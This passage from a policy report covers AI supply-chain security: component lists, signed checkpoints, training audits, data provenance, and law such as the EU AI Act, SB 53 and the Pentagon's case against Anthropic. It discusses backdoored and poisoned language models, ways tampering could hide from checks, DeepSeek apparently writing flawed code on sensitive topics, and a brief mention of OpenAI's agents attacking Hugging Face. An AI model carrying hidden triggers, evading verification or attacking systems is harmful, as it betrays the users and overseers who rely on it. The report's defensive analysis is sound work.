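The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated their baseline for component lists in July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that the update adds ten fields, including a hash for each component and the signature of the list's author. A list must now cover indirect dependencies at every depth, whereas the 2021 version required only the top level. This matters because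 malware can arrive through an indirect dependency, as it did in the LiteLLM case, when the FutureSearch engineer got it through a plugin's dependency. A list's author must also state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that the new baseline does not cover verifying that a list is accurate.

For AI component lists, CISA refers readers to a document that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. It suggests about 50 voluntary fields, including a hash of the weights, any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make this one, and the hash and origin of each dataset. The record of earlier models would show which later models may have inherited a backdoor. The group warns that a list is not enough without other security tools, such as ones that look up known vulnerabilities.

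In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary document can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They support component lists for AI but describe the practice as still at an early stage, with no broad agreement on what a list must contain. A customer who asks two suppliers for a list today may get documents that are hard to compare.

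CycloneDX is one of the two dominant formats for component lists. It has covered AI models since 2023, and the standards body Ecma adopted version 1.7 in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, uses Alibaba's Qwen-7B as its main example and identifies the model by a 40-character code for one exact version on Hugging Face. A name alone would be less safe because the files it refers to can change, as happened with the Trivy scanner's version labels. The guide also covers prompt templates, which could contain a backdoor.

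CycloneDX 2.0 was due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, each claim in a component list will carry its evidence, the method behind it and the name of whoever made it. A supplier's claim that its training data is clean could then appear beside an auditor's different conclusion. The new version can also record both what an AI agent may do and what someone has observed it doing.

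The other format, SPDX, is also being revised. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a test release from January 2026 with updated sections on AI and datasets. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* introduced Pitloom, a tool that generates component lists from common model file formats. Such a tool can save typing, but it can extract only what the model's maker put in the files, and weights don't reveal which datasets produced them.

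The figures on adoption of component lists mostly concern ordinary software. OWASP CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that use its format, and SPDX reports that official Python releases have included SPDX lists since version 3.14. Neither report shows how many AI models come with a list. The best evidence for AI is anecdotal. Friedman and Leiserson know of several companies that sell such lists as a service, and of more than one major contractor that claims to make them internally.

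### Why training is harder to verify than compilation

If a build is reproducible, a suspicious customer can recompile the source, perhaps in a few minutes, and compare the two hashes. Repeating the training of a frontier model would take months and a large data centre, and during training there is no approved version of the weights to compare against.

A developer could in theory keep a copy of the weights from every step. For the trillion-weight model, each copy takes 2 terabytes. If training takes 500,000 steps, the copies total 1 million terabytes, or 1 exabyte. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also record other information at each step, including the state of the optimiser, which is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. Common optimisers keep two extra numbers per weight, often at four bytes each. That brings each copy to 10 terabytes and the total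 to 5 exabytes.

Saving and signing a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is more practical. This produces 500 checkpoints, which take 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) without the optimiser's state and 5 petabytes with it. For the steps in between, the developer could record only a hash of the weights. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 500,000 steps would fit in 16 megabytes, although calculating them would slow training somewhat. Nobody can recover the weights from the hashes, but recording them would prevent an insider from later inventing a false history of the run.

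A signature on a checkpoint doesn't show that nobody tampered with the training. If an intruder edits the weights at step 200,500, the signed checkpoint for step 201,000 will contain the edit.

An auditor can fill this gap by re-running part of the training. The developer logs the data used in each step, its order, the settings and the random numbers. The auditor then loads, for example, the checkpoint from step 200,000, repeats the next 1,000 steps from the log and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint from step 201,000. A large difference suggests that something other than the recorded training changed the weights.

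Repeating 25 of the 500 segments, chosen at random, takes about 5% of the computing of the original run. The auditor has about a 93% chance of picking at least one altered segment if someone tampered with 50, but only a 5% chance if they tampered with one. Random checks are much better at catching prolonged interference than at catching a single edit like Lazarus. After a known break-in, the auditor can do better by repeating the segments from the days when the intruder had access.

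The comparison is rarely exact, because the same program with the same data can give slightly different weights. Computers round after each calculation, and thousands of chips may add the numbers in a different order each time. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. In training, such differences carry over into every later step and can grow. The auditor therefore has to accept some mismatch, and an attacker may be able to hide a small change within it.

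Programmers can force chips to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. But even a perfect re-run would only confirm that the recorded program and data produced these weights. If the data was poisoned, the auditor would get the same backdoor.

### Where the data came from

Provenance records for training data start with each item's source and collection time. A hash of each item adds protection when a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses. If a page has changed, its hash no longer matches the one in the list, and the downloader can discard the page.

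Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every later change to the data, including which filters ran and what they removed. For text written by an AI model, the developer should record which model wrote it, because models can pass traits to one another through data that looks harmless. Data from outside companies is harder to vouch for, so Banerjee and Aarne call for research on ways for suppliers to prove its integrity, such as a record of everyone who handled it.

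The filters need protection too, because an insider could replace a good filter with a weak one. A developer can check for this by adding known malicious samples to the incoming data. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. The developer has to remove the samples before training.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering the data after the developer has saved it. Copies in several places, with regular hash checks, protect against accidents and make tampering harder. But these measures preserve poisoned documents just as well as clean ones. Provenance records don't reveal poison directly either, because a malicious file from a public code repository would have an accurate record of its origin.

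The records become much more useful once someone has found the first poisoned document. The developer can then look for others from the same source, see which training runs used them and at which steps, and go back to a checkpoint from before the first of those steps, all of which would be guesswork without the records.

### Is the served model the approved one?

A developer can verify a model and still serve a different one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that someone independent confirm that the model on the servers matches the approved checkpoint. A log should record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave. They also recommend repeating hash checks while the model is in use, since an attacker could swap the weights after the first check.

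An intruder who controls the server could make its software report the expected hash while running other weights. A check through hardware that the server's ordinary software can't override would therefore be preferable.

The check has to cover more than the weights. The two unapproved edits to Grok changed only its system prompt, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an altered prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. Developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes the file's hash. They need to record that step and sign the result, or the approved hash won't match the file on the servers.

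Customers who reach a model over the internet can't perform any of these checks. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, notes that model signing covers stored files but not the answers a model gives. According to the draft, no product in use signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. The draft proposes a method for doing so, which could reveal a swapped model. But if the developer had approved a backdoored model, its malicious answers would be signed too.

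### What to adopt first

A developer's most useful first step would be to sign every checkpoint and release, and have its servers refuse anything unsigned. This makes it much harder to swap a model's weights between approval and use. Free tools exist for this, and signing costs very little compared with training. The signature should cover the system prompt and settings from the start, because they are easier to edit than weights.

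Records of training should come next: the data in each batch, the filters, the settings and regular checkpoints, all kept in storage that the people running the training can't edit. Nobody can create these records afterwards, so a developer that delays may find a backdoor and have no way to tell which checkpoints are clean.

The third priority is isolated builds for the software that trains and serves the model, because a signature is much less useful if an attacker inside the build can get malicious code signed. According to SLSA, Level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build services, which is a reason not to wait for it before doing the first two.

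Component lists can come later, since they mostly speed up the response to a problem that someone else has found. But a company that downloads its models instead of training them should start with component lists and signature checks, because it has little training of its own to record and needs to know what it has downloaded.

Partial re-runs and hardware checks on servers come last because they cost the most and depend on unfinished research. Banerjee and Aarne also expect companies to resist many protective measures that slow their staff down. Re-runs can be delayed, though, because a developer can repeat part of an old run years later if it has kept its checkpoints, batches and random numbers and can still run the old software on similar chips.

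## Who is responsible under current law and policy?

A developer with complete records can still decide who sees them. Suppose a contractor abroad poisons the post-training data of a US company's coding model. A German bank uses the model, and an intruder later breaks into the bank's systems through a flaw in code the model wrote. The developer holds the data, checkpoints and logs that could show what happened. The bank bears much of the loss but can only query the model. The contractor may be beyond the reach of both countries' courts, or may never be identified.

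Someone has to prevent such attacks, report them and pay for the damage. The developer is best placed to prevent and report them, since only it can check the data and compare the checkpoints. The law gives it some of these duties, but they depend heavily on the kind of product and whether anyone has been hurt.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a plan for securing the weights | 1 January 2026 |
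| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Secure the model and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Report severe security incidents within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers | Compensate people harmed by defective products | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
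| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers and importers of machines | Protect safety software and record changes to it | 20 January 2027 |

### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign its security chapter agree to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers, to check training data for signs of tampering, and to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but can show their compliance in other ways.

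The Act itself defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or major damage to property. A developer that finds a backdoor before anyone has used it may therefore have no duty under the Act to report it. The code's wider wording could still cover the break-in used to plant it.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems explicitly mention data poisoning and model poisoning. High-risk systems include software that decides who gets a loan, like the model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, but not an ordinary coding model. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as August 2028 for AI built into certain products.

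Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company must report an incident that could put malicious code into its product or its users' systems, even if it hasn't yet caused harm. The company must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The tampered Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace seven weeks after this duty began, so an incident of that kind may well have to be reported if the product is sold in the EU. Volunteers who give software away, like many maintainers of small npm packages, mostly fall outside the Act. From December 2027, a company that builds their code into a commercial product must check it with due care. It seems right to give the company this duty, since it earns the money and can afford the checks. But the Act covers products, and a model that customers can only reach over the internet may not count as one.

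The most specific rules apply to robots. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must protect the software that safety depends on against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to that software, legitimate or not. A log of the safety software's versions must stay available for five years after each upload. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off the G1's collision detection, and a robot with that weakness would have trouble meeting these requirements. Importers also have duties, which helps when the maker is abroad. Robots on the market before 20 January 2027 do not have to be changed to comply.

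The law helps the bank least with compensation. The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This partly solves the problem of who holds the records. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for lost money. Someone whose hand was cut by a backdoored robot could claim under it, while the bank would have to rely on its contract with the developer and on national law.

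### California's law and its gap

SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish, and follow, their measures for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Few other laws so directly address an insider who edits weights. But each company chooses its own measures, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than such a model costs to train.

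The reporting duty under SB 53 is narrower than the security duty. An unauthorised change to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other clauses cover catastrophic harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developer. A company that found a backdoor in its coding model, with nobody injured, could probably choose not to report it without breaking the law. Disclosure would then depend on staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel.

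Congress is considering bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none has become law.

### When is a supplier a "supply-chain risk"?

The US government has more power as a customer than as a regulator. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a supplier that poses a supply-chain risk. That includes the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe planted changes well. In 2026, a court had to decide how much "otherwise manipulate" covers.

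The case grew out of a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

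In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic under the other law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

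On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). FASCSA covers manipulation by any person, not just an adversary, and this difference in wording may partly explain why the two courts disagreed.

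Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had also argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions and had bypassed the normal process for ending a contract.

The Pentagon has a real concern, because an army that depends on a model is vulnerable if the supplier can change the model's behavior, whatever the supplier's motive. But customers who know about a restriction that the developer chose and announced can plan around it or buy something else, which they can't do with a hidden backdoor. The majority relied on Anthropic's open restrictions and on what the company might do later, not on the discovery of a hidden change. After this ruling, a buyer can't infer from the label "supply-chain risk" that a product may contain hidden code.

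The FASCSA designation remains in force, as does the California injunction against the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The article advises defence contractors to keep looking for direct and indirect uses of Claude in their Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic said after the decision that it was considering further review.

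### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same law against DeepSeek in the summer of 2026 and published the order on 20 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its models. Contractors must make a reasonable search for these products and have three business days to report any they find, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

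Most of the stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to company systems, so a federal employee's questions could reach Chinese intelligence. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS also said the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, but that the research DHS cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to keep the app off work phones, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor in the model's weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

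### Chinese open-weight models

A month later, the Republican chairmen of two House committees issued a much broader warning. After a seven-month investigation, they compared Chinese open-weight models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They expect models to be even harder to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin.

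These models are already common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models. That figure excludes everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, component lists for AI, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The recommendations would also bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on such models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

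Much of the report's argument is about issues other than planted changes. It accuses Chinese developers of copying American models by using fake accounts to collect the models' answers, and it warns that companies could become dependent on suppliers who can later raise prices or restrict access. It also cites break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That is an outsider misusing a capable model, and the model may have worked as its developer intended.

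The report addresses hidden behaviour in its fifth finding, that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Audits of deliberately altered models support the general point that tests miss problems. But Uren finds the report vague on specific risks and objects that hard-to-detect problems could exist in any AI system, wherever it was made. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they can publish.

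The most relevant public evidence is a study by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington research institute FDD, raises the possibility that this was deliberate. The pattern resembles a backdoor, with the sensitive subject as the trigger. But training a model to avoid certain subjects could also unintentionally make it work worse whenever they come up. As with Unitree's flaws, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the company's internal records. If DeepSeek chose the behaviour itself, it isn't a planted change, for the same reason that the Go1's tunnel isn't.

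War on the Rocks calls hidden backdoors "a well-established feature of today's open weight model landscape", citing an experiment by Souly and colleagues. The researchers planted those backdoors themselves, so their result doesn't show that any Chinese developer has done so. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models, citing "geopolitical risk" rather than a flaw it had found.

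There are good reasons to use these models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers use them over the internet, although this comparison excludes the cost of running a downloaded model. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility", while closed ones gave it limited flexibility. In an open letter about open-weight models in general, Microsoft (2026) argues that customers keep control of their data and don't get locked into one provider, though Microsoft also sells the computing power on which such models run. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee released, the chairmen accepted that cost, customisation and independence from a few suppliers are practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according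 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models*.

Running a downloaded model on one's own servers also removes the main risk that DHS described, since the questions need not go to China. Any backdoor would remain, but the customer can examine the weights, which isn't possible with most closed American models. DoorDash says it checks model files against their hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats everything a model produces as untrusted. Treating output as untrusted is the most useful of these precautions against a backdoor that was in the model from the start, because the file would still match its hash.

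A rule based on origin alone would also miss the attack in the 2028 story, where Chinese officers poison an American company's model. Refusing Chinese models is still sensible for a government office that handles secrets, because better tests can't determine who has legal power over the developer. For an app that rewrites restaurant menus, restricting what the model can do probably helps more than knowing which country it came from.

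### Four proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne make four proposals that would apply to American developers, whose models the House report treats as the safe alternative.

Under one proposal, the government would pay for attack exercises. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms would try to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The firms would start with full access and get less in later rounds, to show how strong the defences must be. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and still exposed serious weaknesses in military networks. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

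This is probably the most valuable of the four, because nobody knows how often a real company would notice a planted change, and the exercises would produce at least some numbers. They have limits, which Banerjee and Aarne partly acknowledge. The firms would attack copies of the training systems, since damaging a real run could cost millions, and nobody yet knows how to rehearse the poisoning of pre-training data. Because two teams would split the work, no exercise would test whether an intruder could get from a stolen password to an altered model unnoticed. The results would be classified, so a bank choosing between two suppliers wouldn't learn which one had failed.

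The second proposal is for NIST to issue voluntary standards that extend RAND's security levels from theft to tampering. Level 3 should withstand attacks by about 10 professionals with up to $1 million, Level 4 about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and Level 5 about 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. Companies could ignore a voluntary standard, but agencies could require a certain level in their contracts. Regulators and judges could also use the standard to decide whether a company's security was "adequate".

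The third proposal is a centre, run by DHS, where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share information about threats. If one developer found poisoned documents in its data, the others could search for the same documents within hours. The government's AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but for critical infrastructure companies that use AI rather than AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne want a legal guarantee that sharing this information doesn't break competition law.

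That guarantee may not be enough after the Anthropic ruling. The government is also a customer, so if a company reports a tampered model, the government could use the report as a reason to exclude the company. Companies would share more if the law barred agencies from using these reports in procurement decisions, at least when the company reports promptly and fixes the problem. But an agency might then have to keep buying from a supplier it had good reason to distrust.

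Finally, they propose three research programmes, on detecting altered models, securing training systems, and limiting the damage an untrusted model can do. The first would continue TrojAI's work, with one team planting changes and another searching for them. Detectors have performed poorly on large models, so the case for more research is strong, though results could take years.

Banerjee and Aarne present the package as a way to improve security without burdening industry with regulation. That makes it easier to adopt, but none of its four measures would require a developer to tell customers about a backdoor or compensate them.

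### Should outsiders audit the developer?

An independent audit could give customers some of the evidence that only the developer holds. It matters most when the suspect is an executive with authority over the company's own investigators. The EU has taken some steps toward such audits. Signatories of its code of practice agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a suitable evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code.

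However, giving auditors access also creates security risks. Training data and earlier checkpoints help auditors most, so a useful auditor needs to see some of the company's most valuable secrets, and possibly the filters that keep poisoned data out. Each auditor also becomes a new insider who could misuse that access. If one person in 1,000 would do so, bringing in 20 auditors adds about a 2% chance that at least one of them would. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit someone at a small auditing firm than at the developer.

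Developers can reduce these risks without refusing audits by having auditors work on the company's premises, with read-only access, on machines that block copying. Auditors could still steal ideas, but they could hardly plant anything. A company that lets contractors handle its training data can't argue very convincingly that a supervised auditor is too dangerous.

An audit can also give false comfort, because a developer that pays for it may choose a lenient firm or limit what the firm examines. Auditors should therefore publish what access they had, what they looked for and how often their methods find changes planted as tests.

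Regular audits would be safest and most informative if they concentrated on records that show who can edit the weights, whether anyone bypassed an approval, and whether the model on the servers is the one the company signed. Checking these records requires access to much less secret material than searching the model does, and it gives clearer answers. Auditors could get the weights and training data when there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as a break-in or a warning from an employee. If a search of the model then reports hidden code, the report is much more likely to be correct, which makes the extra exposure easier to justify. OpenAI and Grafana Labs voluntarily brought in outside investigators after the TanStack attack. A law could require an outside investigation whenever someone has gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one has been hurt yet.
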